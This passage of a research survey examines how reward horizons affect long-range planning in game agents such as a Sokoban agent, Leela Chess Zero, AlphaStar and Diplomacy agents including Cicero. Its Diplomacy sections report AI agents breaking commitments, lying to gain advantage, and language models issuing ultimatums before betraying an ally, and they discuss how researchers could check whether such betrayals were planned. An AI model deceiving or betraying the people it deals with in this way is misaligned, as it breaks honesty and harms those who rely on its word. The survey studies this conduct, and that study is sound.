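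Distant success still mattered despite the discount. Finishing a level earned 10 points and placing a box earned 1. After discounting, finishing a level 50 steps later was worth about 2.2 points, more than placing a box immediately. At the start of a Dota 2 match, by contrast, discounting made OpenAI Five's reward for winning worth less than many small gains available soon.

The same study shows that information a probe can read from an agent can have little effect on the agent's behaviour. The researchers edited the information each probe read and counted how often the agent's behaviour changed to match. The table gives each probe's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of events it detected with the share of its predictions that were right.

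| What the probe predicted | F1 score | Edits that changed behaviour to match |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box would move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent would move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box the agent would push next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target the agent would fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

Probes could often predict which box the agent would push next, but editing that information rarely affected the agent's choice. Edits to the box directions worked much better, succeeding 82.5% of the time when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any that would not obviously ruin the level. These edits changed only the square where the box currently stood, so they are better evidence about the next push than about one 50 steps away.

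The agent also tended to walk in circles early in a level, although each step reduced its score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its internal plan improved faster during these detours than at other times. Forcing it to wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. The agent appears to have learned to accept a small penalty for more time to think, which would make little sense if it only reacted.

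Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then found where this agent stored its plans. Parts of its memory, which they called path channels, marked the squares where a box or the agent would later move in a given direction. Some predicted movements more than ten steps ahead. When the researchers stopped the 59 path channels from carrying information between steps, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

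The network builds a route forwards from the box and backwards from the target. If the route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can emerge. The earlier study tentatively concluded that the agent did not search by comparing the values of several plans. The later one describes how competing routes suppress each other until the strongest remains, and argues that a route's strength works somewhat like a value.

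These strengths did not shrink with distance the way discounted rewards do. The agent still preferred short routes, but only because a short route usually connects the box to the target first. The researchers could exploit this to make it choose the longer of two routes. So training with a discount factor of 0.97 did not build a matching discount into the agent's plans.

### Looking ahead in chess

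Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and asked whether the network looked ahead on its own. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. They counted each player's turn as a separate move, so the third move is the network's next move after the opponent replies.

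A probe could predict this third move with 92% accuracy, while a similar probe on a network with random settings found the destination square only 15% of the time. To test whether the information mattered, the researchers replaced the network's activity on one square with activity from a slightly altered position. Doing this to the third move's destination was typically enough to lower a 50% probability of the correct first move to 13%. Apart from the first move's destination and the square that differed in the altered position, even the most influential other square would have lowered it on average only to about 37%.

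They also found a connection that carried information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Removing this connection, one of about 1.5 million numbers of its kind, was enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes could identify the seventh move only with low accuracy, and it seemed close to the network's limit. The effects varied greatly with the type of position. Cruz also found signs that the network processed alternative lines of play, which the first study had not tested. Probes could also identify the opponent's moves, but replacing the activity on the squares of those moves had no clear direct effect.

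Leela's network learned to imitate the choices of a search that had already examined future moves, so its look-ahead doesn't show that short-horizon training can produce planning. The Sokoban agent is a closer parallel to OpenAI Five because it learned from discounted rewards.

Later work on Leela suggests that a network can look ahead and still favor moves out of learned habit. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a position where the network could give checkmate in one move. It assigned that move a probability of 28.8% and a more cautious move 35.8%. They traced this preference to the weight the network put on defensive considerations.

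Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles in which the network's middle layers had the right move but its final output did not. Tests like those of Jenner and colleagues showed that look-ahead was working in these positions and still affected the probability of the correct move. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the late layers usually replaced them with quieter moves. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's value function rated the position after the correct move higher. When the researchers steered the network away from its bias toward safety, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

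## AlphaStar: reward for the whole match and strategy from human games

Like OpenAI Five, AlphaStar learned a long real-time game and beat professionals, but its reward horizon covered the whole match. Vinyals and colleagues did not discount its reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so a win counted as much at the first action as at the last, and no strategy within a match could extend beyond the horizon. AlphaStar therefore can't show whether strategy can extend beyond a short horizon, but it helps show whether a horizon covering the whole match is enough to produce long-range strategy.

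### Ten minutes with and without a discount

AlphaStar's undiscounted horizon and OpenAI Five's discounted one were fairly close in minutes. AlphaStar's matches lasted about ten minutes, and OpenAI Five finished training with a half-life of 9.7 minutes. With that half-life, a win at the end of a typical StarCraft II match would still have had about half its full weight at the start. The horizons differed more as a share of the match, because 9.7 minutes is about a fifth of a typical Dota 2 game.

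The agents differed more in their other rewards. OpenAI Five's intermediate rewards could outweigh a distant win. AlphaStar's only other rewards were for following human strategies, so even a moderate discount might have barely changed its choices, except to make it prefer faster wins. DeepMind did not publish a test of AlphaStar with a discount, so it is unknown how much leaving it out helped.

An undiscounted reward still has to influence early decisions. AlphaStar used bootstrapping and a rule called the upgoing policy update to carry the result back to them. The rule credits an earlier move with what actually followed, as long as the player's later moves look at least as good as the value function predicted. When a later move looks worse than predicted, the rule uses the value estimate instead, so a later blunder need not count against a good opening.

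In tests against fixed opponents, adding this rule raised the average win rate from 73% to 82%. The quality of the value function mattered much more. During training, it received information about the opponent's side of the game that the policy never had. Without this information, the average win rate was 22%.

### How human games supplied the strategies

AlphaStar's training began with imitation. A network learned to predict each player's next action in 971,000 replays (recorded games) by players in the top 22%. The team then refined it on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. This stage used no rewards, so it had no reward horizon. But if a player constructs a building at minute three to prepare for an attack at minute seven, an agent that copies the building has begun the same preparation, even if it doesn't predict the attack.

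Imitation worked better than some researchers expected. *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* (Irpan, 2019) discusses an early version of AlphaStar that reached the level of a Gold player, a middling rank, through imitation alone. Irpan had assumed that imitation would need more human games than StarCraft's publisher could provide, because a StarCraft game has thousands of decision points, while a game of Go has at most 200 to 250 moves.

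Human games continued to guide the agent during reinforcement learning. The team extracted a statistic, z, from each replay. It recorded the first 20 buildings and units the player made, in order, and which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared during the game. The main agents often played with a z drawn at random from the human data and earned extra reward for following it. The reward for following the build order depended on how many changes would turn the agent's sequence into the human one.

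Each type of extra reward was active only a quarter of the time, and in some games the agent had no z and chose its own strategy. It also played without z in its later online games against people. Throughout reinforcement learning, a separate penalty applied whenever the agent's action probabilities differed from those of the imitation network.

Like OpenAI Five's reward for towers, the extra reward gave the agent feedback on its progress within minutes. But OpenAI's staff had to decide what a tower was worth, while DeepMind's team relied on human players' choices to identify openings worth trying.

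Vinyals and colleagues relied on human games because AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, so random exploration would almost never find a good strategy thousands of steps long. Switching to aircraft also makes an agent worse at first, so training would discourage the early steps of the switch before the agent learned their purpose. DeepMind's October 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, said that even with strong self-play there would be "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies without prior knowledge.

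*StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced the game as a research challenge, had already provided some evidence for this. It reported that the standard learning agents of the time could not learn to beat even the easiest built-in opponent in the full game.

### Removing the human data

The team tested each use of human data in a simplified setting with one map and one of the game's three playable races, the Protoss. The ratings below use the Elo scale, where stronger players have higher numbers and a bot that never acts is rated 0.

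| Training method | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation alone | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with z and its extra rewards as well | 1,540 |

The game's own "Very Easy" bot scored 418 and its "Elite" bot 603. An agent with an undiscounted reward and no human data was weaker than the "Very Easy" bot, while an agent that only imitated people beat both bots comfortably, so a horizon covering the whole match was not enough on its own.

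Reinforcement learning that started from the imitation network gained only 84 points over imitation alone. Most of the later gain came from the penalty, which added 380. DeepMind's October announcement suggests this is because some strategies are easier to improve than others, so ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates on the easier ones and abandons the others before it has learned to use them well. The penalty kept those harder strategies in use long enough to improve.

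Each of these runs lasted at most 10 billion steps, which would take a little over two days at the training system's usual speed, while the final agents trained for 44 days. The agent without human data might have improved with more time. Some of the test opponents had also learned to follow particular human strategies, which an agent trained only against itself might never have met. The agent's low score is strong evidence that human games made learning much faster, but weaker evidence that learning without them is impossible.

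### From imitation to Grandmaster

DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official online matchmaking service, where it played under anonymous accounts. The version trained only by imitation had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. After the full 44 days of training, the three final agents, one for each race, had ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835. These ratings placed them above 99.8% of ranked players and in Grandmaster, the highest league.

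Human games can't account for all of this improvement, but the ratings don't show how much of it was better strategy. Better reflexes alone would raise AlphaStar's rating without extending the range of its strategy. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional who advised the team, credited AlphaStar with both the reflexes and speed of the best professionals and "strategies and a style that are entirely its own".

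One experiment suggests that fast control can interfere with learning strategy. AlphaStar had a limit on how many actions it could take in five seconds, and agents trained with a looser limit performed worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggested that these agents may have focused more on refining small-scale fighting than on learning varied strategies. If so, removing the discount does not stop an agent from concentrating on skills that bring quick results.

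### What the league added

An agent that trains only against itself may learn to beat its current strategy but forget how to beat an earlier one. It can then cycle endlessly through strategies, as if switching between rock, paper and scissors. DeepMind addressed this by training a league of agents with different roles. The main agents tried to beat every agent in the league, including saved copies of earlier agents. Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat.

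In the simplified setting, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The exploiters periodically restarted from the imitation network, so they also kept bringing human strategies back into the league.

The league changed how far ahead it was worth preparing. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement of an earlier version, reports that risky early attacks were popular at first. As training continued, agents abandoned them for other approaches, such as building more workers than usual to strengthen their economy. Building extra workers is a clear case of preparation, because it uses resources immediately and helps only if the player survives long enough to benefit. Agents probably made this change because their opponents had learned to stop the early attacks.

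Opponents do not always force this change. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) rebuilt AlphaStar's method at Tencent but generated games at about 1/73 of the original rate. They too started from human replays and set γ to 1. In several attempts, the main agent still settled within days on one of two early attacks. An agent can therefore favour quick wins without any discount, so OpenAI Five's preference for early pressure need not have come from its discount.

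Han and colleagues thought their agents had explored too little, so they added more human knowledge. They trained some exploiters on human games that featured particular units or strategies. They also wrote rules for steps that the agent was slow to discover, such as upgrading its main building, which is required to produce a unit that counters enemy aircraft. A player may need this step only once in a match of thousands of actions, so the agent had few chances to learn its value.

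After 57 days, their agent won all 24 games against two players in Master, the league below Grandmaster, and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters. It played only one race on one map, and it did not have to move a camera as people do.

### Where AlphaStar was weak

In December 2018, the earlier version of AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. It could see everything visible to its units at once, without moving a camera. DeepMind then trained a prototype that had to use a camera, and Komincz beat it in a live exhibition game in January 2019.

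*AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on a StarCraft fan site, describes a game in which the prototype built a large army of one unit, the Stalker. Komincz scouted carefully and overpowered it with an army of another unit, the Immortal. This looks like a strategic failure, because the agent did not change its army when Komincz prepared a counter. However, this was a single game, and the prototype had trained for only seven days.

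OpenAI Five also responded poorly to a particular style of play. Members of the public repeatedly beat it by avoiding the group fights it favored. AlphaStar was rewarded for the whole match, so a short horizon can't explain its weakness, but limited experience against opponents who exploit it can.

The final version was stronger, and its Battle.net opponents had less chance to find its weaknesses because they did not know who they were facing. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games. Komincz said in October 2019 that he could still spot some weaknesses.

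David Churchill, a computer scientist who runs a StarCraft AI tournament and reviewed the paper, said in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II* that he thought some people could still beat AlphaStar. He also pointed out that it would need training on any new map, while people adapt much faster. This suggests that AlphaStar relied partly on habits suited to particular maps.

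### Learning without human games

Some later StarCraft research relied even more heavily on human games. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) proposed a test in which agents learn from a fixed set of recorded games, drawn from nearly five million played by people.

The best evidence that an agent can manage without human games comes from Generals.io, a simpler real-time strategy game on a grid. Players expand their territory, build up armies and try to capture each other's base. Investment matters here too, because capturing a castle uses up 40 to 50 units and weakens the player for a while, but the castle then produces units for the rest of the game.

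Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent from random play with no human games. Its only reward was for winning or losing, without a discount. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month test and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

AlphaStar's training games averaged about 730 turns, or six minutes at the speed people play. As in OpenAI Five's training, later changes in the value estimates counted for less. In AlphaStar's training, their weight fell by 10% per turn. The direct effect of a later event halved in under seven turns, so information about the result had to reach the opening mostly through bootstrapping.

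With the bases at their normal distance, the agent almost never captured the enemy's base by chance early in training. Straka and colleagues therefore started the bases two to six steps apart and moved them further apart as the agent improved. This produced enough early wins for the agent to learn from, without giving it any advice about strategy.

Extra rewards for intermediate progress still made learning faster. In a smaller experiment, agents trained with these rewards led those trained without them by 150 Elo points after one day and by 90 after two. The shrinking lead suggests that, in Generals.io at least, the extra rewards mainly save training time. StarCraft II is a much harder test because AlphaStar has 10²⁶ actions to choose from, compared with a few thousand each turn for a Generals.io player.

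In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) avoided random exploration altogether by asking language models to write programs that play StarCraft II. Each model began with an empty file and a description of the game, but no replays, and improved its program by running test games. The finished program played without consulting the model.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote three programs that won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games against the hardest built-in opponent, which has unfair advantages. Programs written by an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, won none at that level. A programmer can write a long build order directly, instead of waiting for thousands of random actions to produce it. But the models' training text probably included material about StarCraft, so they may have started with human strategic knowledge even without replays. The programs also played only against built-in opponents,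 so their results don't show whether an agent could reach AlphaStar's level against people without learning from human games.

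## Diplomacy agents: planning one turn with an estimate of the whole game

Before each move, Cicero simulated only the current turn, but it judged the outcome by predicting how the whole game would end. AlphaStar also had a reward that covered a whole match, but it did not search at all. Cicero therefore shows how much long-range strategy an agent can get from a good estimate of the final result with very little lookahead. Cicero also had to talk to people about later turns, and its designers gave it much less foresight for those conversations.

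### How Cicero chose its orders

All orders in Diplomacy take effect at once, so a player's best orders depend on what the other six players order. Bakhtin and colleagues treated each turn as a small game of its own, whose payoffs are the final scores the value function predicts from the resulting board.

Cicero also had to predict what people would do, and a model that only imitated human games was easy to fool. In one position, such a model gave a 94% chance that England would convoy an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this, and the model switched to an 85% chance of Belgium. The model had learned from human games, where such thanks usually follow a real agreement.

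An algorithm called piKL makes these predictions more sensible. It assumes that each player wants a high payoff but also tends to play as people do, so player i chooses the policy πᵢ that maximises

U(πᵢ) = u(πᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ, τᵢ)

Here u(πᵢ) is the expected payoff, given what the other players are likely to do. The anchor policy, τᵢ, is the imitation model's forecast of how a person would play after the conversation so far. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chosen probabilities depart from that forecast and is zero when they match it. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human play.

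Suppose a player can either hold or attack. People hold 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, and the value function predicts a final score of 0.20 after holding and 0.25 after attacking. Playing as people do gives an expected score of 0.21 with no penalty. Always attacking gives 0.25, but D is then ln(1/0.2), or 1.61. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.161, which leaves 0.089, so always attacking is worse than playing as people do.

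The best policy lies in between, giving each action a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's expected payoff. In this example, the odds of attacking are the human odds of 1 to 4 multiplied by exp(0.05/λ).

| λ | Human odds of attacking multiplied by | Probability of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 148 | 97% |
| 0.001 | 5 × 10²¹ | Almost 100% |

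It was uncertain how closely each opponent would follow human habits, so Cicero drew λ at random from six values that normally ranged from 0.001 to 0.3. It considered 35 sets of orders for each player. Because conversations in Diplomacy are private, it ran a separate 256-round calculation with each of the other six players, using only the messages it had exchanged with that player.

For its own orders, Cicero picked the action with the highest value of u + λ ln τ, with λ = 0.003. In the example, attacking scores 0.245 and holding scores 0.199, so Cicero attacks. It would hold only if attacking improved the predicted final score by less than about 0.004. Cicero therefore expected other players to behave much like people, but followed human habits in its own play only when no alternative was more than slightly better.

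### The estimate that covered the rest of the game

Any view beyond the current turn had to come from the value function, which Cicero's team trained through self-play, using a version of piKL to keep play close to human play. Training used bootstrapping over a single turn and reduced the error

½ [V(s) − Σ σ(a′) V(f(s, a′))]²

where σ(a′) is the probability that the players jointly choose orders a′, and f(s, a′) is the board those orders produce. The formula contains no discount factor, so a supply centre that Cicero will hold at the end of the game counts fully from the first turn.

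The scoring system made growth especially valuable. If nobody wins outright, each player's score is the square of its number of centres, divided by the sum of all players' squared centre counts. With final holdings of 10, 8, 6, 4, 3, 3 and 0 centres, the leader has 29% of the centres but 43% of the score.

Training on human results alone would have been harder, because the data set contained only about 100,000 final outcomes and each outcome is weak evidence of the value of any one earlier position. When Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the value function with one learned only from human games, Cicero's average score against six agents that imitated people fell from 32.0% to 25.8%. Both scores are well above the 14.3% that equally strong players would average, so even an estimate based on human games was useful.

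The value function took the board and recent orders as input, but not messages, and estimated how games between fairly humanlike players would continue from there. Cicero could therefore choose orders in one year that would improve its score several years later.

In one example, Cicero was playing France and offered England a truce so that England could concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. Cicero's moves depended on England's reply. When England agreed, Cicero estimated an 85% chance that England would withdraw its fleet, pulled back its own fleet and began to move its armies away from the coast. When England refused angrily, Cicero predicted an attack and struck at Edinburgh. When England asked it to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland as well, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept the armies on the coast.

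Most of the benefit of a truce comes later, when the freed units can fight elsewhere. Cicero could prefer a truce without simulating those later fights, as long as its value function rated the board after a mutual withdrawal above the board after another round of fighting.

### Promises about later turns

Cicero's messages were based on a shorter horizon than its moves. A language model wrote each message from an intent, a set of planned orders for Cicero and the player it was addressing. Cicero's planning supplied the orders for the current turn, and a model that imitated human players supplied those for later turns, up to the next round of movement.

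Bakhtin and colleagues limited Cicero's search to the current turn to save time, and because the future board was too uncertain for the best later orders to matter much. So when Cicero told an ally what it would do next season, it described what a person might plan in that position. The search had not tested whether the plan was good, and Cicero was not committed to following it.

The team acknowledged that Cicero reasoned about dialogue "purely in terms of players' actions for the current turn". It did not model how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. One of its message filters estimated how each possible message would change the recipient's orders that turn, then scored the result with the value function. This filter would have given a good score to a lie that won a centre immediately but cost Cicero an ally three years later, unless the resulting board already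 showed the damage.

But the same paper gives an example in which Cicero, playing Austria, built an alliance with Italy by discussing longer-term strategy. Italy asked whether to attack Turkey or head west. Cicero recommended a Lepanto, a well-known Italian attack on Turkey by sea, and pointed out that Turkey had committed heavily against Russia. Italy agreed but said it would need help in 1902, which Cicero promised.

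The example is compatible with the admitted limitation. Human players often discuss plans like the Lepanto, so a model trained on nearly 13 million of their messages can discuss them too. If Italy's player then acts on the conversation, the alliance is real whether or not Cicero planned it. The example came from a test game against one of the paper's authors, and it does not show whether Cicero kept its promise.

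An earlier promise could still influence Cicero's later moves, because the imitation model took past messages as input when it forecast each player's orders. If people usually keep such a promise, the anchor policy would favour keeping it. This influence was weak for Cicero's own orders because its λ was so small. An early promise could also drop out of the model's input, which was limited to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), since Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game.

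Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), said that the agent could deduce that it would need a particular player's support later in the game and then "craft a strategy to win that person's favor". Cicero might well have behaved in a way that looked like this, but the method in the paper had no step for identifying a future ally and working out how to win them over.

### Results against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 opponents who did not know it was an AI. Its mean score was 25.8%, and its opponents' was 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

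One-turn search with a whole-game value estimate was enough to outplay most people in this league, but that doesn't show that Cicero could have matched the best players in a slower game. Marcus pointed out that each turn allowed only five minutes for negotiation, which probably favoured the computer. Human players might do better in a longer format. Bakhtin and colleagues also thought that longer negotiations would be a harder test.

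Marcus also objected that Cicero did not explicitly represent other players' thoughts, such as the idea that threatening Germany might drive it into an alliance with Russia. Cicero did estimate what each player would do given the messages that player had seen, which is part of what people do when they imagine another player's view. But Marcus's example involves effects that unfold over several turns, and Cicero could reason about those only through the board.

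Marcus doubted that much of Cicero's design would carry over to other tasks that combine action with conversation, such as planning a wedding or negotiating a work schedule. By contrast, AlphaZero, which learned Go entirely through self-play, would need little new work from its developers to handle a larger Go board.

### Did strategy or communication win the games?

Persuasion might have accounted for much of Cicero's long-range success, since an alliance can benefit a player for years. Bakhtin and colleagues found that talking helped Cicero coordinate within a turn. In an average league game, 2.6 of the supporting orders between Cicero and other players matched a move that was actually made, compared with 2.1 if Cicero had given the orders it planned before any conversation. The human players averaged 3.5.

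*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) tested the value of communication more directly, in 180 games played among seven copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages to one another and four could not. Depending on the game, the three could use ordinary language, send only messages about game actions, or send random messages from old human games.

The best of these conditions, in which players could send messages about game actions, gained a player about 0.2 supply centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing as France instead of Russia, the middling power in these games, gained 2.8, about 14 times as much.

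This is good evidence that Cicero's tactics could succeed without conversation, but the design limited what conversation could achieve, because each talking copy had only two possible partners, who might be on the other side of the map. Cicero's developers found a larger effect of conversation when they tested a version that neither sent messages nor took them into account. It scored 10.5% against six ordinary copies of Cicero, while an equal player would have scored 14.3%.

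The developers' other tests show why communication is hard to measure without human players. Cicero's score against six agents that imitated human play rose from 32.0% to 50.4% when it sent about four times as many messages. Removing the intents that tied its messages to its plans did not reduce its score. The imitation agents had apparently learned to associate frequent friendly messages with cooperation, so they cooperated with any player that sent many messages.

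Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran two dozen games between Cicero and people. Before each negotiation, the people entered the orders they planned to give. The researchers counted it as persuasion if a player later gave an order that someone else had suggested and that was not in the original plan. They counted it as a broken commitment if a player agreed to an action and then did not carry it out. Players also marked which of their own messages were lies.

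Cicero won nearly every game, including games against top players, but it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the human players, who could reliably tell which players were Cicero. The researchers described its communication as transactional, whereas top human players concentrate on building alliances.

The number of wins exaggerates Cicero's advantage because copies of it filled 99 of the 168 places, so a copy would have won about 59% of the games even if all players had been equally good. The findings on persuasion are more informative. They suggest that Cicero succeeded over a whole game mainly by choosing good positions each turn, and much less by cultivating relationships.

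### Earlier agents that played without messages

Three earlier agents from the same company played no-press Diplomacy, in which players cannot send messages. They show which parts of Cicero's method were needed for long-range play.

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced SearchBot, the first of these agents. SearchBot learned to imitate human play from 46,148 games, without reinforcement learning. Its value function learned to predict the final score directly, so there was no discount. The agent searched over orders for the current turn only. It then simulated two or three more rounds of movement, assuming everyone played like the imitation model, and applied the value function to the result.

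Simulating more than three or four rounds did not improve SearchBot's play, but searching the current turn improved it greatly. Against six copies of an older agent, the imitation model scored 20.2% alone and 51.1% with search. SearchBot averaged 26.6% in 116 anonymous games against people and ranked 17th of 901 players on the site where it played.

SearchBot still sometimes played in ways that look short-sighted. When one power was about to win unless the others united, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the players it needed as allies. Gray and colleagues found that in some of these positions the search had not included any orders that could have prevented the loss. They also suggested that the agent had seen too few endgames, and that it could not predict how players would react to an attack because its input included only the board and the latest orders.

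Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed some of SearchBot's games. He gave it 9 out of 10 for a game as Germany, calling its play "aggressive early and then clinical late". He gave it 3 out of 10 for a game as Italy, in which it kept switching between attacking Austria and leaving it alone. He wrote that Italy requires patience and that the agent was "showing none at all". An agent can therefore play impatiently even with an undiscounted estimate of the final score. If two plans look almost equally good, an agent that replans every turn can switch back and forth between them as its estimate changes slightly.

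In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained the next agent, DORA, entirely through self-play, with no human games or shaped reward. Its value function first learned to predict final results from games with randomly chosen candidate orders, then switched to one-turn bootstrapping. The update rule includes a discount factor, γ, but the paper's tables of settings do not list its value. The paper's proof that the method works in two-player games omits the discount factor, which is equivalent to setting γ to 1.

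Finding good orders was harder than looking far ahead, because a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders in a turn. In one position, France was doing well unless Austria found one of two sets of orders, and a random choice had about a one-in-a-million chance of being either. DORA found such moves by starting with orders that already looked good and making small changes, usually involving units near each other.

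In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. This is evidence that agents can learn long-range play without human examples or intermediate rewards. AlphaStar learned very little without human games, but DORA's problem was easier in one respect, because it had the exact rules and could simulate the result of any orders. It could therefore compare thousands of alternatives without playing them out.

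DORA did much worse with seven players. One copy scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, below the 14.3% that an equally strong player would average. But one SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six copies of DORA. Two copies of DORA from separate training runs also did badly against each other. In each case, the players who shared the majority's style of play won.

The likely reason is that allies have to coordinate. Two players may be able to attack either of two regions together, and either attack works if both players choose it. Agents that train together settle on a convention, but people or other agents may have settled on a different one. Human data was therefore valuable in Diplomacy for a different reason than in StarCraft II. Agents learned from it what their partners expected, which they could not have worked out by planning further ahead.

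*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diplodocus. Its training kept DORA's learning formulas, including γ, but used a form of piKL to hold self-play close to human play. During games, Diplodocus searched one turn ahead and considered up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.

| Agent | How it learned to value a position | Discount | Search before each move | Human games |
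|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | From final scores in human games | None | Current turn, plus two or three simulated rounds of movement | Basis of all its training |
| DORA | Self-play | γ in the formula | Current turn, plus two simulated rounds of movement | None |
| Diplodocus | Self-play kept near human play | γ in the formula | Current turn | Anchor for training and search |
| Cicero | Self-play kept near human play | None in the formula | Current turn | Anchor for training and search, and source of its dialogue |

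Two versions of Diplodocus, along with DORA and another agent, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. The two versions averaged scores of 27% and 26%, the highest of any players with more than two games. DORA averaged 13%. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but three experts who reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest.

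The tournament also shortened the horizon independently of γ. To keep games to a few hours, the organisers planned to give each game a 20% chance of ending at the start of each year from 1909 to 1912, and a 40% chance from 1913. Diplodocus trained with the same rule. A game therefore had a 0.8⁴, or 41%, chance of including the year 1912, so a move whose only benefit came in that year was worth less than half as much as it would be in a game certain to last that long. A possible early end has much the same effect as a discount, but here the effect began only after eight years of play.

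Diplodocus also shows one of the clearer signs of early preparation. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), when it played Germany it often surprised expert players by relying mainly on fleets in the early game. People traditionally play Germany with armies. One player quoted there had adopted some of its ideas but avoided the full opening because it meant "going all in" on an alliance to an uncomfortable degree.

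Fleets built in the first years limit what Germany can do on land, so building them makes sense only if the alliance holds and the fleets later become useful. People rarely played this way, so the agent is unlikely to have copied the choice from human games. Self-play had probably trained its value function to predict good results from such positions. The choice doesn't show that the agent foresaw how the alliance would develop, since its search covered only the current turn.

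### Language models at the board

In more recent work, general-purpose language models play Diplomacy. They receive a description of the board and the messages so far, then write their own messages and orders. They have no value function trained on Diplomacy and no built-in search, so any plan for later turns has to come from what they learned in general training and what they write as they play.

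*SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that negotiation made some models play worse. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, ended with far fewer supply centres when it could exchange messages. DeepSeek-R1, a similar model, showed no significant decline.

The models mostly proposed deals that benefited both sides, and their messages matched their stated objectives more than 98% of the time. This consistency is poor evidence of long-range planning, because the models adapted poorly when another player betrayed them or a new alliance formed, and o1 seemed overwhelmed by the volume of messages.

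*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which presents software that lets any language model play the full game, gives two cases that look more strategic. In the first, Kimi-K2, a model from Moonshot AI, played France against Devstral-Small, a smaller model playing Italy. In autumn 1906, France demanded that Italy withdraw two armies from near the border. It promised to redirect one of its own armies and discuss a demilitarised zone if Italy complied, and threatened to invade otherwise. Italy complied fully, but France still invaded in spring 1908.

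The invasion came three rounds of movement after the ultimatum, and an Italian withdrawal would have made it easier. If Kimi-K2 demanded the withdrawal in order to invade later, it was planning at least three rounds ahead. But the same events would have followed if it had made the demand in 1906 only to secure its border, then decided to invade in 1908 because Italy was weak. The paper describes the invasion both as planned and as opportunistic. A record of the invasion plan from the time of the ultimatum would help to decide between the two.

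In the second case, Kimi-K2, playing Turkey, gave in to aggressive demands from OpenAI's o3, playing Russia. The board was still contested in autumn 1903, but by autumn 1905 Russia had eliminated Turkey. o3 could have been following a patient strategy of extracting concessions and then using them to destroy a neighbour, but the same thing would happen if a stronger player simply demanded as much as it could get every turn.

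*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) observes that many studies of language models in the game focus on final results and pay little attention to how negotiations develop. This is partly why researchers know little about how often models prepare their betrayals. The paper also notes earlier work in which changing the prompt made models negotiate more adversarially, without any retraining. A betrayal may therefore reflect the model's instructions as much as any strategy of its own.

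The models in these two sets of games date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so current systems may not share their failures to adapt. For a more direct test, researchers could have each model record its private plans every turn, then check whether a betrayal appears in those plans before the moves that make it possible. They could also replay the game from the same position with the earlier plans deleted. If the betrayal happened just as often, it probably did not depend on a long-standing plan.

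## Whether the lesson carries over to language-model agents

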